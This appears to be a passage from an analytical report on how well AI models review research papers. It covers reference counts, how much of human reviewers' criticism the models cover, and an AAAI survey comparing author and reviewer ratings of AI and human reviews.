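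A high number of references to a paper is weak evidence of depth. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, referred to the papers more than twice as often as people did. The number also depended on the prompt, and a more detailed one raised DeepSeek-V3's average from 0.15 references to 0.84 and Qwen's from 2.57 to 4.96. The models received only the extracted text of each paper, so they could refer to a figure but could not have looked at it.

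A comment on the altered mathematics paper can cite specific parts of it without testing any of its claims, as in "Table 2 and Section 4 demonstrate strong gains on GSM8K." The comment "No experiment reports the 7% improvement" identifies the error, though it cites no table or section. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between mentioning a flawed figure and diagnosing it.

Żurawicki and colleagues defend the count as a rough indicator of how precisely a review refers to parts of the paper. It correlated with a trained model's ratings of this precision at 0.39 for generated reviews and 0.30 for human ones. The count would not measure depth even if the correlation were perfect, because a comment can refer precisely to a table and still be wrong about it.

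Their comparison of content is more favourable to the models. On papers from 2025, GPT-5's reviews covered 93% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Each GPT-5 review listed about 10 weaknesses, compared with 5 or 6 in a human review. A small model was used to match the weaknesses, and a general complaint about limited experiments might match several specific ones. Still, a GPT-5 review probably contains most of a human reviewer's objections, within a much longer list.

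### What authors and reviewers thought

The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from people who received AI reviews of real submissions. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members at the AAAI conference and collected 5,834 responses, each about one AI or human review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2.

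| The review ... | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made technical errors of its own | +0.22 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |

The AI reviews' advantage in finding technical errors was the largest for any of the nine statements compared, and it is substantial on a five-point scale. It fits the planted-error tests, in which recent models found most mistakes in equations and numbers. But respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own than the human reviews did.

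The AI reviews did less well at assessing significance, which was not among their five largest advantages. In written comments on the pilot, the most common complaint was that the reviews misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact, and the next most common was that they nitpicked. Among reviewers and committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Almost as many, 47%, agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

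The survey probably overstates the preference for AI reviews somewhat. About two-thirds of the ratings of AI reviews came from reviewers and committee members, while about two-thirds of the ratings of human reviews came from authors, so the difference in averages partly reflects who gave the ratings. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and committee members did. They may well have resented human reviewers, who could recommend rejection, while the AI gave no scores or recommendations. Everyone also knew which review came from the AI, and nobody checked whether the technical errors it reported were real.
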